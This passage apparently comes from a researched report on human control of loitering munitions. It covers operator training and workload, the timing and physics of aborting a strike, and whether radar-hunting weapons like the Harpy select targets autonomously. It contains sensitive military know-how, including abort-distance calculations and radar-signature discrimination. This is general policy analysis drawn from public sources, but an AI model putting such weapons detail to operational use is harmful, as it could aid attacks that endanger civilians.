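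If the two employees' account is true, their refusal delayed the attack but did not prevent it, because other people at the company were willing to take the controls. The two employees were civilians who could leave their jobs. A soldier who refuses an order may face a court martial, although the law forbids soldiers to obey some orders. An operator's conscience is therefore a useful safeguard against a hasty or mistaken attack, but a weak one against a superior who is determined to go ahead.

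### How much training operators receive

An operator is more likely to question an approval if training has covered when to do so. Public information on training consists mostly of course lengths. The 2025 Switchblade 600 course at Fort Hood took five days. In April 2022 the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said that a small number of Ukrainian soldiers already in the United States had received a couple of days of Switchblade training so that they could teach others at home. He also said that experienced drone operators would need only minimal training on the Phoenix Ghost, another American loitering munition.

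Two days may well be enough to learn the controls, since the onboard computer does most of the flying. Learning to tell a military truck from a civilian one in a poor infrared image surely takes longer, but some students already have that skill when they arrive. A Ukrainian soldier who had spent weeks flying reconnaissance drones over Russian positions might have been better at it than the instructor.

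Practice with live weapons is expensive. In *Loitering Munitions in Modern Combat*, Williams (2025), a pseudonymous American special forces officer, cites a planned US Army purchase of 294 Switchblade 600s at $170,000 each. If 30 operators each fired one in training, they would use about a tenth of the purchase, worth about $5 million. Williams complains that small units cannot request loitering munitions in their yearly allocation of training ammunition. Many training ranges also restrict drone flights because of civilian air traffic. In his view, firing one at a static range or in a yearly exercise does not resemble real use. This is one officer's opinion, though the prices are consistent with it.

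Simulators would be an obvious way to fill the gap. They could also let operators practise decisions that a firing range rarely presents, such as aborting when a child runs into the camera's view. A crew that fires one live munition a year at an old vehicle hull has every reason to complete the attack, so it gets no practice at aborting.

Formal requirements for operators depend partly on how a service classifies the weapon. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* requires operators of drones weighing 21 to 55 pounds to complete an approved course and, with some exceptions, reserves these drones for Marines whose main job is flying them. A loitering munition of that weight might fall under this rule, or the Corps might treat it as a missile, with different training rules. Breaking Defense reports that Hegseth ordered the services' shared minimum training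 standards loosened so that they would no longer cover the two lightest groups of drones. Standards written for larger aircraft may have been a poor fit for a drone that a squad carries in a backpack. Each service can still set demanding standards for its own operators.

Bode and Watts urge states to publish the "level and character" of the training that operators of loitering munitions receive, which would be more informative than course lengths. Useful details would include how many doubtful targets a student has to judge, how many mistakes an instructor will accept, and whether students can fail for attacking when they should have aborted.

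### One operator and several munitions

Everything so far assumes one operator for each munition, but manufacturers want one operator to control several. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, claims that one person can control ten Warmates. This is believable if "control" means sending ten aircraft to their holding areas and monitoring their batteries, but much less so if the operator must also examine ten targets.

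An early experiment by the engineers Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain is the closest test of the claim. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise simulated missiles modelled on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can receive a new target in flight. Each participant handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent targets as these appeared, while also doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies of air traffic controllers, who performed worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

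The Navy experiment gives WB Group only limited support. Ten Warmates fall within the range that the participants could handle, but the participants only had to replan flights by deciding which missile should go to which target. Studying live video of each target and judging whether the people beside it are soldiers takes more attention, so an operator who must do this can probably handle fewer munitions.

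The experiment's other main result was that performance fell noticeably once participants were busy more than about 70% of the time. This result is more useful for loitering munitions because we can apply the threshold to any number of weapons if we know how often each needs a decision and how long the decision takes.

Suppose a proper check of a target takes 30 seconds. If ten munitions find targets at the same moment, the operator needs five minutes to check them all, and the average wait for an answer is 2 minutes 45 seconds. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h covers more than 4 km in five minutes, so the last target could be in a village by the time the operator finishes checking it. Battery life also limits the time available. A Switchblade 300 Block 20 at its full range has two or three minutes to spare over the target area, enough for an operator to check only four to six targets.

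Ten simultaneous requests are an extreme case, but an operator can still be overloaded when requests are spread out. If each of the ten munitions needs a 30-second check every five minutes on average, the operator is busy all the time. To keep the operator busy only 70% of the time, each munition could need a check only about once every seven minutes. Requests also tend to bunch together, because enemy vehicles often travel in groups. Even if requests arrive at random, the average wait before a check begins is 30 × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds, where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. The wait is 35 seconds at 70% and 135 seconds at 90%. The formula assumes a large number of weapons, so the waits for ten would be somewhat shorter, but they would still rise steeply as the operator got busier.

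Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, counted the time aircraft wait in line for an operator, the time the operator needs to reorient when switching between aircraft, and the time lost when the operator fails to notice that an aircraft needs attention. Including all these waits cut their estimates of how many aircraft one person could manage by up to 67%, and unnoticed requests caused most of the delay. Even in a highly automated system, where aircraft acted by themselves unless the operator objected, the estimate fell by 36%. This weakens the case for putting a human on the loop to save labour, since operators can't stop a problem they haven't noticed.

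Newer field trials show that one person can direct far more machines when each machine needs fewer decisions from that person. In the final exercise of OFFSET, an American military research programme that ended in 2021, a single "swarm commander" directed more than a hundred small air and ground robots. The commander could order whole groups to surround a building, for example, without steering each robot. The commander's workload repeatedly rose above the researchers' threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm's movements, but it did not test whether that person could properly approve a hundred separate strikes.

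An army that wants many munitions and careful approval could add operators. Five people sharing the ten simultaneous requests would finish in one minute. The army could also launch the munitions at intervals so they arrive one after another, but it would lose the advantage of overwhelming an air defence with many at once. Both options reduce the savings from having one operator supervise ten weapons.

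Otherwise the checks have to get shorter. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt defensive systems that have to react at once. At five seconds each, ten checks would take 50 seconds. The group wants to stop people from approving strikes without examining them, and five seconds is better than none. But the West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds just to classify a single aircraft. Five seconds is enough time to notice little more than an obvious mistake, such as a target box drawn around a bus.

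The operator could also approve all ten targets with one tap. This would be reasonable for ten tanks in an open field if someone had already examined each tank. If nobody has looked at the targets individually, the tap amounts to class approval, even though the system recorded a human decision.

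## How an attack is aborted, and when it is too late

An abort is the last chance to correct an approval, and it lets an operator meet the legal duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But even when everything works, an abort takes time, during which the munition keeps approaching the target.

### From the street to the pull-up

Suppose a Switchblade is diving at a parked truck when a cyclist comes round the corner. The camera image reaches the operator's screen a fraction of a second later. The operator has to notice the cyclist, judge them to be probably a civilian and decide to stop. On the original Switchblade, the operator then pulls back on a joystick, as William Nichols, who ran the US Army's programme for these weapons, told C4ISRNET (2015). The command travels by radio to the munition, which raises its nose. Like any aircraft pulling out of a dive, it still loses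 some height before it levels out.

The pull-up may fail, so it helps if the warhead is already disarmed. GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* reproduces the Army's requirements of January 2022, under which the munition must disarm automatically when the operator waves it off. A disarmed munition should be less likely to explode if it clips a wall. The operator presumably also has to take the deliberate step of arming it again before another attack.

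AeroVironment's patent *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* describes an aircraft that can break off an attack and return to searching for a target, either on a radio signal or when its own software detects a change in the scene. The software wouldn't have to wait for the operator, which would save the time normally needed to send video, react to it and send a command back. But a patent doesn't show that any Switchblade in service works this way. Detecting a change in the scene is also a crude test, since drifting smoke might trigger it and it would miss a person who had been standing by the target all along. It could still be a useful backup to the operator, because after a false alarm the aircraft usually only has to fly another circuit.

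### What the munition does next

The operator may recommit the munition against the same target once the cyclist has gone, send it to another target, or return it to loitering. Elbit Systems' *Flies Like a UAS, Strikes Like a Missile* describes almost the same situation with the company's SkyStriker, in which civilians suddenly appear and the operator orders the munition back to loitering until conditions are right. The SkyStriker can loiter for up to two hours with its lighter warhead, so the operator has time to wait. An original Switchblade 300 that has flown out to its full range of 10 km has at most about nine minutes left.

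If no acceptable target turns up, the SkyStriker can fly home and land by parachute, but the Switchblade 300 can't. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* notes that the operator can destroy the Switchblade in flight when its battery is running out, and the Army requires a self-destruct command. This gives a crew with a nearly flat battery a poor incentive, because calling off a doubtful attack means throwing away a weapon that probably costs about $50,000. The Army seems to want something better, since its requirements list a munition that can return and fly again as a goal, though not as a minimum.

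Detonating the munition in the air can still harm people. Nichols compared the Switchblade's warhead to a shotgun that fires its pellets in the direction of flight. This protects people behind and beside the munition, but if the operator detonates it while it is still pointing at a busy street, the pellets could hit people there. Pulling up first is safer if there is time.

If there isn't time, the operator may still be able to steer the munition into empty ground. The soldier at Fort Hood who spoke of adjusting until impact may have meant this. A munition turning at three times the acceleration of gravity (3 g) would move about 15 m sideways in one second. That could save somebody from a small warhead if there is open ground nearby, but the munition still explodes and the operator can't make a second attempt. Gunners can steer some older guided missiles off target in the same way, but those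 missiles can't come round again as a loitering munition can.

### What the makers claim

AeroVironment has advertised the Switchblade's abort function from the start. Shephard Media's *AeroVironment wins $4.9m US Army contract*, which covers a 2011 order, mentions that the operator can call off a strike even after arming the weapon. The company's 2020 announcement of the Switchblade 600, carried by ASDNews as *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, claims that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and also that they can abort "at any time", a phrase that Seapower repeated. The second claim can't be literally true, because a munition one metre from its target is too close to miss it.

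Nichols told C4ISRNET that the operator can wave off the missile until about four seconds before detonation. The Army's 2022 requirements also use four seconds, as both the minimum and the goal, although for range, endurance and several other properties the goal is more ambitious than the minimum. Either the Army thought four seconds was good enough or it doubted that anyone could do much better.

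Elbit says an operator can abort a SkyStriker attack until two seconds before impact, according to Israel Defense's *Elbit Systems Unveils SkyStriker*. Elbit Systems' later brochure, *SkyStriker* (2022), lists "abort, go-around and re-engage capabilities" but gives no time. Army Technology repeats the two-second figure and adds that the weapon ensures human oversight even when GPS and communications are unavailable. That oversight could mean that a person approved the target earlier, but it can't include the ability to abort, which requires a working communications link.

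IAI doesn't give the latest time or distance at which the Mini Harpy or the Harop can abort an attack. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes the company as promising operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". IAI's statement doesn't make clear whether the operator has a useful picture when the Mini Harpy is homing in on a radar's transmissions. For the Harop, IAI's 2025 brochure lists an "attack and abort capability" and a choice of shallow or steep dives, but doesn't mention a second attack after an abort. A second attack should be possible, since a weapon with nine hours of endurance normally has flying time to spare.

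None of these claims includes the speed and angle of the dive, or how often the abort worked in tests. Most are also unclear about which event the time refers to. "Two seconds before impact" could be the last moment for the cyclist to appear, for the operator to press the button or for the munition to start pulling up. The Switchblade figure is the clearest, because C4ISRNET links the four seconds to the moment when the operator pulls the joystick.

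"Wave-off" can mean declining to start an attack or stopping one already under way. In The War Zone's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*, AeroVironment uses the term in the first sense, describing a newer drone that finds a target by itself and sends back a picture so that the user can choose whether to engage or "wave off and continue searching". Stopping a dive is harder, and Red Dragon's radio allows only limited contact at critical moments.

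### How far away is too late

The munition travels toward the target during every step of the abort, so the distance at which an abort stops being possible is

abort distance = speed × (image delay + decision time + command delay + manoeuvre time).

Suppose a munition is diving at 50 m/s. The image takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, who takes 1.0 second to decide. The command takes 0.2 seconds to travel, and the munition takes 0.5 seconds to pull up. In those 2.0 seconds the munition covers 100 m. If a cyclist appears beside the target truck when the munition is less than 100 m away, the operator can't stop the strike. At 100 m/s the distance is 200 m. At either speed, a person running at 5 m/s covers 10 m in those two seconds, enough to get from a doorway to the side of the truck.

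These numbers are illustrative, but we can check most of them. The speed is about right for the Switchblade, since AeroVironment gives top speeds of 100 mph (45 m/s) for the 300 and 115 mph (51 m/s) for the 600.

The link delays assumed here are plausible for a short, direct radio link. Makers of consumer camera drones typically quote video delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and an encrypted military link might be somewhat slower. Delays can be much longer on longer links. A U.S. Air Force crew member described a 1.5-second delay on a larger drone. If that replaced the 0.5 seconds assumed here for both directions, the total would rise to 3.0 seconds and the distance to 150 m.

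One second for the decision is optimistic. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light they are waiting for comes on, but an operator has to interpret a picture. American highway engineers allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking. An operator that slow would need 175 m. An operator who took seven seconds to judge whether someone was a civilian, the shorter time limit in the West Point experiment, would need 400 m. At the end of a dive, an operator can therefore only react to a person who appears, without time for careful judgment, and will probably react well only if training has already settled what to do, for example with a rule to abort whenever an unidentified person enters the picture.

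The manoeuvre time is the least certain value, and it isn't really a constant, because a faster munition needs more room to turn and a steeper dive requires a bigger turn. If the munition dives at speed *v* and angle *θ*, turns with a steady acceleration *a*, and only has to avoid flat ground, it loses as much height in the turn as it would in *v* × tan(*θ*/2) / *a* seconds of straight flight at the dive angle. At 50 m/s and 3 g, this gives the assumed half second for a dive of about 33 degrees. The table uses the same link delays and decision time as before.

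| Dive speed | Abort distance, 33° dive | Abort distance, 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 100 m | 125 m |
| 100 m/s | 250 m | 345 m |

The simple estimate of 200 m at 100 m/s is therefore too low unless the faster munition can also turn twice as hard.

The two seconds in Elbit's claim almost certainly begin when the operator presses the button. The SkyStriker dives at up to 300 knots, or 154 m/s. If the two seconds began when the cyclist appeared, only half a second would remain for the turn, and by the same formula the weapon would have to pull more than 9 g even in a 33-degree dive. If they begin when the operator presses the button, it needs under 3 g in that dive and about 5 g in a 60-degree one, which is much more believable. The image and the decision add 1.3 seconds, so the operator can respond only to things that happen at least 3.3 seconds before impact, when a SkyStriker at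 full speed is still about 510 m away.

For the Switchblade, adding the same 1.3 seconds to the Army's four seconds gives 5.3 seconds. In that time, a person could run 26 m and a car at 50 km/h could travel 74 m. The Army's four seconds from joystick to detonation is far longer than the illustrative 0.7 seconds for the command and the turn. The Army may have included a large safety margin, or a small aircraft with folding wings may turn slowly.

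The operator has very little time to both see and act. The Army's minimum requirement is that an operator can recognize a person from 250 m away in daylight. A Switchblade 300 at top speed covers the last 237 m in 5.3 seconds, and within that distance it is too late to respond to anything new. An operator whose camera only just met the requirement would start to recognize people about a third of a second before that point. At night the requirement is to recognize a vehicle from 200 m, which is already too close. Real cameras may be better than the minimum, and the Army's goal of 500 m by day would give the operator about six seconds. The operator can also look around for longer before committing, and should, because being able to abort doesn't make up for a hurried look beforehand.

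### What shrinks the window

Crews have good military reasons to choose fast, steep dives. A fast munition gives the target less time to move or shoot back, and a steep dive can reach over a wall or hit the thin armour on top of a tank. Such dives also lengthen the abort distance, so a commander who expects civilians nearby might prefer a slower, shallower approach where the weapon allows it. IAI's Rotem L, a small quadcopter munition, reportedly dives at only about 25 m/s, so it would cover 50 m during the original two-second delay.

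Hills and buildings can also block the link near the ground. Suppose the operator's antenna is 2 m high, a ridge 20 m high stands 1 km away and the target is 3 km away on the far side. A straight line from the antenna over the ridge passes 56 m above the target. A munition in a 33-degree dive at 50 m/s drops below that line two seconds before impact, so the abort command has to arrive before then. This increases the abort distance from 100 m to about 180 m. Radio waves bend a little around obstacles, so the real cut-off is less sharp. A steeper dive shortens the hidden part of the flight but makes pulling out harder. The Army's requirements say one control unit must be able to hand a munition over to another in flight, so a second operator with a clear view could take over for the attack. If the munition loses its link altogether, for instance through jamming, its response depends on its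 programming.

An operator can also have plenty of time to abort and still not do it. People who have decided they are looking at an enemy tend to notice what fits and explain away what doesn't. The best evidence comes from larger drones. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows the conversation between an American Predator crew watching a convoy in Afghanistan and the analysts screening its video. When the analysts reported a possible weapon, which the crew thought they had also seen, the pilot passed it on immediately. Two minutes later the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and the crew was much less receptive. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* reports that the pilot and the Army captain who called in the airstrike disregarded the analysts' warnings about children. The strike killed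 at least 15 people.

Nobody involved in the 2021 Kabul strike noticed evidence of a child that was visible in the video two minutes before the attack. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found it when he reviewed the footage, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Said pointed out that he had weeks to study the footage, while the people involved had hours to take everything in and decide. Two minutes is more than twenty times as long as a Switchblade operator needs to wave off an attack. An operator who has just chosen a target and armed the weapon is probably at least as prone to fixation as the Kabul crews were, and usually has fewer people watching the same screen. A second person whose only job is to look for reasons to stop could help, provided that person can call the abort directly.

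Divided attention has a similar effect. The Army wants one Switchblade control unit to communicate with several missiles at once. If an operator switches between two video feeds every five seconds, up to five seconds can pass before the operator looks at the right one, which at 50 m/s adds up to 250 m to the abort distance. The obvious precaution is to let only one munition dive at a time and watch only its feed until it hits, though this rules out a simultaneous attack.

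### Aborts in combat

Almost all the public evidence that operators use the abort in combat comes from one remark. The Army began fielding the Switchblade in Afghanistan in 2012, and in 2015 Nichols told C4ISRNET that the wave-off had prevented civilian casualties there on "more than a dozen occasions". He was comparing it with "mortars and other weapons where a man is not in the loop".

The comparison with mortars is fair as far as the weapons themselves are concerned. A mortar bomb fired at a target a few kilometres away is in the air for about 30 seconds, long enough for a person to run 150 m, and nobody can recall it, or an artillery shell or unguided rocket, after firing. With the Switchblade, the period in which nobody can respond is only about five seconds, so even a mediocre abort function is a large improvement on none.

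It is harder to tell whether the wave-offs saved lives overall. In the same interview, Nichols said that the Switchblade let troops use firepower in places where nearby civilians would otherwise have ruled it out. If so, troops without a Switchblade might not have attacked at all in some of those dozen cases, rather than attacking with mortars. In such cases, the wave-off prevented a danger that the Switchblade had created. To judge the net effect, we would also need to know how often operators tried to abort too late, and how often a Switchblade hit civilians whom nobody had seen.

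Nichols gave no dates or places and declined to say how many Switchblades the Army had sent. He also ran the programme, so he had an interest in its reputation. Still, his claim is modest and specific enough to be believable, and it is decent evidence that soldiers did wave off real attacks. We can't work out from it how often they did so, because a dozen wave-offs could have come from fifty attacks or from a thousand.

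AeroVironment had delivered thousands of Switchblades by October 2025 (ASDNews, *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition*, 2025), but there seems to be no newer public count of wave-offs, and none at all for the SkyStriker, Harop or Mini Harpy. Bode and Watts ran into the same lack of data when they tried to assess how good human control over these weapons is. Data is scarce partly because a successful abort leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Armies and manufacturers publish videos of burning tanks, and journalists can visit a crater, but an aborted attack appears only in the operator's own recording. An army could publish how many attacks its operators began, how many they tried to abort and how many of those attempts failed, without revealing where any of them took place.

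## Anti-radiation weapons that choose a radar without an operator

IAI's original Harpy attacks a radar without anyone approving that particular target, and IAI mentions no operator who could call off the attack. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found only two weapons in service that select their own targets with nobody able to intervene. They were the Harpy and the PMK-2, a Russian and Chinese sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

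### How a Harpy finds a radar

A radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes, so it gives away its position whenever it is on. An anti-radiation seeker is a receiver that picks up these pulses, finds their source and steers the weapon toward it. An air-defence crew can hide their radar by switching it off, but then they can't see approaching aircraft.

In June 1982, Israel flew drones over Lebanon's Bekaa Valley to tempt Syrian crews into switching on their radars, and then attacked them with fighters and missiles. TWZ's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones* reports that Israel destroyed 17 of 19 missile sites on the first day. The Harpy combined the roles of decoy and attacker in one expendable aircraft.

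Before launch, people set the Harpy's loitering area, the time and the types of emission it may attack. Watts and Bode describe these emission types as a list of radio frequencies. The munition flies itself to the area, circles, and compares the signals it receives with its target profile. When a signal matches, it dives. IAI's brochures don't explain how the Harpy chooses if several radars match at once.

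IAI advertises that users can launch a Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes it as attacking "any hostile radar activated in its vicinity". The seeker measures a radar's signal but can't detect whether the radar is hostile. People decided before launch that signals of that type in that area would be hostile.

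The weapon can strike many hours after that decision. At 185 km/h, the top speed Scharre and Horowitz give, a Harpy would need about 65 minutes to reach an area 200 km away. With nine hours of endurance, it could then search for almost eight hours.

### When the radar goes silent

Watts and Bode report that if a radar crew switches off its radar while the Harpy is diving, the munition automatically aborts the attack and goes back to loitering. Presumably it can attack again if the radar comes back on or another signal matches its profile.

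This machine abort differs greatly from a wave-off, which an operator can order for any reason, such as a child beside the target or doubt about what the target is. A Harpy aborts because it has lost the radar signal it steers by. If a bus full of passengers stops next to a transmitting radar, the signal stays the same and the Harpy continues its attack. If the crew switch off their radar to surrender, the Harpy aborts, but it would also abort if they were only hiding until it ran out of fuel.

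A machine abort needs no data link, so jamming the link can't prevent it. An abort can also be a military success, because a silent radar can't guide missiles. TWZ points out that a swarm of loitering munitions could keep crews from switching on their radars, so the attacker would achieve its aim without destroying anything. The crews would have to stay silent for as long as the munitions circle, though the attacker may try to provoke them into transmitting, as Azerbaijan did with decoy aircraft in 2020.

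Some newer anti-radiation missiles, such as the American AARGM, can continue an attack after losing the radar's signal by flying to its last known location. A radar crew facing one of these missiles gains much less by switching the radar off.

### Later versions and a Taiwanese counterpart

IAI first showed the Harpy NG ("next generation") in 2016. According to Watts and Bode, it flies farther and longer than the original and its seeker covers a wider range of frequencies. If it can't find the target its operator designated, it can attack a secondary target or ditch in an area chosen beforehand. The mention of a designated target suggests that users can send a Harpy NG after one particular radar as well as any radar of a given type.

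Lappin quotes IAI's Boaz Levy as saying the company designed the Mini Harpy for "fast-moving targets that ‘blink’ for a few seconds at a time". According to Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, which IAI sponsored, the weapon's radar seeker can point its camera at whatever is transmitting, so the operator doesn't have to search a large area "through a straw". The operator can then look at the target before approving an attack, and the camera can keep following the target if it stops transmitting.

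The operator's role in the Mini Harpy is less clear. IAI's website offers the weapon with a man in the loop or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". Earlier accounts suggested that the autonomous mode covered only transmitting radars and an operator had to approve attacks on everything else. But IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". Taken literally, that would extend the autonomous mode to vehicles and perhaps to people. The same brochure advertises a man in the loop "to avoid collateral damage", so the earlier phrase may only mean that software helps with the search. *Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, lists the Mini Harpy among loitering munitions that risk becoming lethal autonomous weapons.

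Some writers call Taiwan's Chien Hsiang a near-copy of the Harpy, but its developer, the state-run National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, calls the similarity a coincidence. Janes (2019) reported the first public display of the production-ready version that August, with a launcher carrying 12. The institute planned to build 104. According to Watts and Bode, the Chien Hsiang reportedly breaks off its attack and resumes circling if a radar switches off, and can then fly more than 500 km while it waits for the signal to return (about two and a half hours, given its range of 1,000 km and endurance of five hours). Analysts think it may be able to attack without a human in the loop, but this is weaker evidence than IAI's plain statement about the Harpy.

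| System | Sensors | Endurance | Who picks the radar | If the radar goes silent | Human abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar seeker | 9 hours | The munition | Resumes loitering | None advertised |
| Harpy NG | Radar seeker with wider coverage | Longer than the original's | The munition, though users can reportedly designate a target | Unclear; has a secondary target or ditching area if it finds nothing | None reported |
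| Mini Harpy | Radar seeker and cameras | 1 to 2 hours, depending on the source | The munition or an operator | Camera can take over | Yes |
| Chien Hsiang | Radar seeker and, reportedly, cameras | 5 hours | Probably the munition | Reportedly resumes circling | Unclear |

If the reports of cameras on the Chien Hsiang are right, IAI is wrong to call the Mini Harpy the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar-homing seeker.

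IAI had earlier planned something similar for the full-size Harpy. In 2000 Flight International reported that the company was developing a version with a data link and a sensor that combined a radar seeker with a camera. Users would launch a "squadron" of Harpys into an area, and a ground station or an aircraft would keep sending them updates on possible targets and set the order of attack. People would therefore have chosen among radars during the flight.

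This version probably did not enter service in that form. A later Flight International report, about American demands that Israel cancel an upgrade of China's Harpys contracted in 2003, still described the link and the second sensor as future improvements. Watts and Bode list the development of a data link among the Harpy's upgrades, but IAI's *HARPY* (2025) mentions neither a link nor a camera, and calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent".

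### Whether the Harop can hunt radars by itself

The Harop is the Harpy's better-known successor, and published accounts differ on whether it has the Harpy's radar seeker. If it does, it can attack without an operator; otherwise, someone has to find the target by camera.

Many accounts describe the Harop as having both radar homing and camera guidance. StrategyPage (2009) described two modes, one that homes on radio emissions and one in which an operator selects targets on camera. Airforce Technology lists an "anti-radar homing system" alongside the cameras. TWZ reports that the Harop carries both sensors on the same flight, so it can locate a radar by its signal and finish the attack by camera if the radar switches off.

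IAI has described the Harop differently for years. Its October 2025 brochure lists only a camera seeker and says that a remote human in the loop supervises the weapon. In an announcement of a naval version, IAI (2017) called the Harpy and Harpy NG autonomous anti-radiation weapons and the Harop a camera-guided one with a man in the loop. In Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*, a company source said the big difference between the Harpy and the Harop was "the replacement of Harpy's radiation seeker" with a camera and the addition of an operator. IAI's claim that the Mini Harpy's pair of sensors is unique also implies that the Harop doesn't have both.

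IAI openly advertises full autonomy for the Harpy and the Mini Harpy, so it seems to have little reason to hide the same feature on the Harop. Manufacturers do have reasons to stress human control, however, so IAI's account isn't enough on its own. An early Flight International report on the Harop also mentions only a camera, with a satellite link through which the operator selects targets.

The accounts on the other side are not all independent. In 2025 TWZ described the Harop's two methods in nearly the same words as in its earlier article, and StrategyPage and Airforce Technology share the phrase "anti-radar homing system". The idea that the Harop homes on radar could come from the dual-sensor Harpy that IAI was planning in 2000, since writers sometimes call the Harop "Harpy 2", but this is a guess. Alternatively, IAI may once have offered a radar seeker as an option or built one for a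 particular customer.

The standard Harop therefore probably has no radar-homing mode. An operator can still find a radar with the camera and attack it, so a report that a Harop destroyed a radar doesn't show that the Harop chose the target by itself.

### Three radars in one loitering area

Suppose an army sends a Harpy to a stretch of coast where it expects to find an enemy air-defence radar. The radar is on a truck beside a farmhouse. A ferry offshore is using its navigation radar, and the local airport has a weather radar.

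The seeker may be able to distinguish the three radars using the target profile. Radars differ in frequency, in the length and spacing of their pulses, and in how their beams move. A ship's radar typically turns 20 to 30 times a minute and a weather radar only a few times. If the army has recorded this type of air-defence radar and the seeker can measure enough of these features, a narrow profile should exclude the ferry and the airport.

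Frequency alone is less reliable, because some air-defence radars, many weather radars and the larger navigation radars on ships all operate at around 3 GHz. Public descriptions of the Harpy mention preset frequencies but do not specify what else, if anything, its seeker compares. A narrow profile would miss an air-defence radar that had changed its settings or that nobody had recorded, so the user has a reason to broaden it, even though it could then also match a weather radar.

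Even a perfect measurement of a radar's signal can't show who owns the radar. A warship may carry the same commercial navigation radar as a ferry, and both sides in a war may use the same model of air-defence radar. The user therefore has to choose an area that keeps the weapon away from radars it shouldn't attack. This could be a serious problem for the Chien Hsiang. Shephard Media's *Taiwan develops anti-radiation ‘kamikaze’ UAV* gives its purpose as swamping weapons that transmit as they cross the Taiwan Strait, and merchant ships with navigation radars cross the strait all the time. A user could leave navigation radars out of the profile, but the weapon would then miss warships that had no other radar switched on.

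Even if the profile works and the Harpy picks the air-defence radar, the signal doesn't show the radar's surroundings or whether its crew is still there. A person with a camera would see the farmhouse and anybody in the yard. They might also see that the crew had abandoned the truck, or that it was parked outside a clinic. The Harpy's warhead weighs 32 kg, according to Flight International, enough to kill people well beyond the truck.

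Planners can estimate the danger to civilians in advance if they know where the radar is and it stays there. But the Harpy is most useful when they don't know the radar's location. A crew could also drive a truck-mounted radar from an empty field to a farmhouse two hours after launch, and the estimate would then be for the wrong place.

An operator using a camera may also be unable to tell from the air whether a parked radar is transmitting or what model it is, especially at night. A radar seeker that points a camera at the source would give the operator both kinds of information, as the Mini Harpy can when a person is in the loop, but this again requires a data link.

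### Whether the Harpy is an autonomous weapon

People who call the Harpy an autonomous weapon do so because its users don't choose the specific radar it attacks. Crichton (2018), in *In Army of None, a field guide to the coming world*, quotes the book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons. Scharre writes that people decide to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and time, "but the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it destroys". Scharre and Horowitz similarly propose defining a weapon as autonomous if it is meant to select and attack targets that no person has specifically decided to attack.

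The opposing view is that this describes a familiar kind of missile. Anti-radiation missiles such as the American HARM have homed in on radars for decades, and few people call them killer robots. StrategyPage's *SEAD For The Frugal And Demanding* (2019) attributes a radar-homing mode to the Harop and compares that mode to HARM. Mind Matters (2023), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, cites the Harpy as an example of AI with a narrow mission. It argues that a weapon with one job is easier to vet, because the number of situations its designers must consider can grow exponentially with its complexity.

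Scharre and Horowitz accept that the Harpy's sensor and software may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's. They distinguish the two weapons by time in the air and area covered. HARM has a range of 90 km and flies at more than 1,200 km/h, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot who fires one without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. They estimate that the Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long as HARM. IAI gives nine hours, which is 120 times as long.

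Suppose radars that match the weapon's profile, but that the planners didn't know about, switch on at a rate *r* per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that searches an area *A* for a time *t* will then meet roughly *r* × *A* × *t* of them on average. The examples below use an invented rate of one such radar per 1,000 km² every ten hours, and the areas are also invented.

| Use | Area searched | Time | Unforeseen matches expected |
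|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy on a wide search | 1,000 km² | 8 hours | 0.8 |
| Harpy sent to a known site | 100 km² | 20 minutes | 0.003 |
| HARM | 100 km² | 4.5 minutes | 0.0008 |

On the wide search, the Harpy has a better than even chance of meeting a radar that nobody had considered, compared with less than one in a thousand for HARM. This is a strong reason to treat the two weapons differently, even if their seekers are identical. No person will have checked the unforeseen radars, though many will be enemy ones that the user would be glad to destroy.

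The middle row supports the other side. A Harpy that briefly searches a small area for a radar its users already know about is much closer to HARM than to a Harpy on a wide search. The boundary is also less sharp than the comparison with HARM suggests. Britain's ALARM missile, since retired, could climb, open a parachute and hang in the air for a few minutes, waiting for a radar to switch back on. No particular waiting time seems to mark the point at which a missile becomes an autonomous weapon. "Autonomous" seems to describe a particular use of the Harpy better than the Harpy in general, although only a weapon with long endurance can carry out the wide search.

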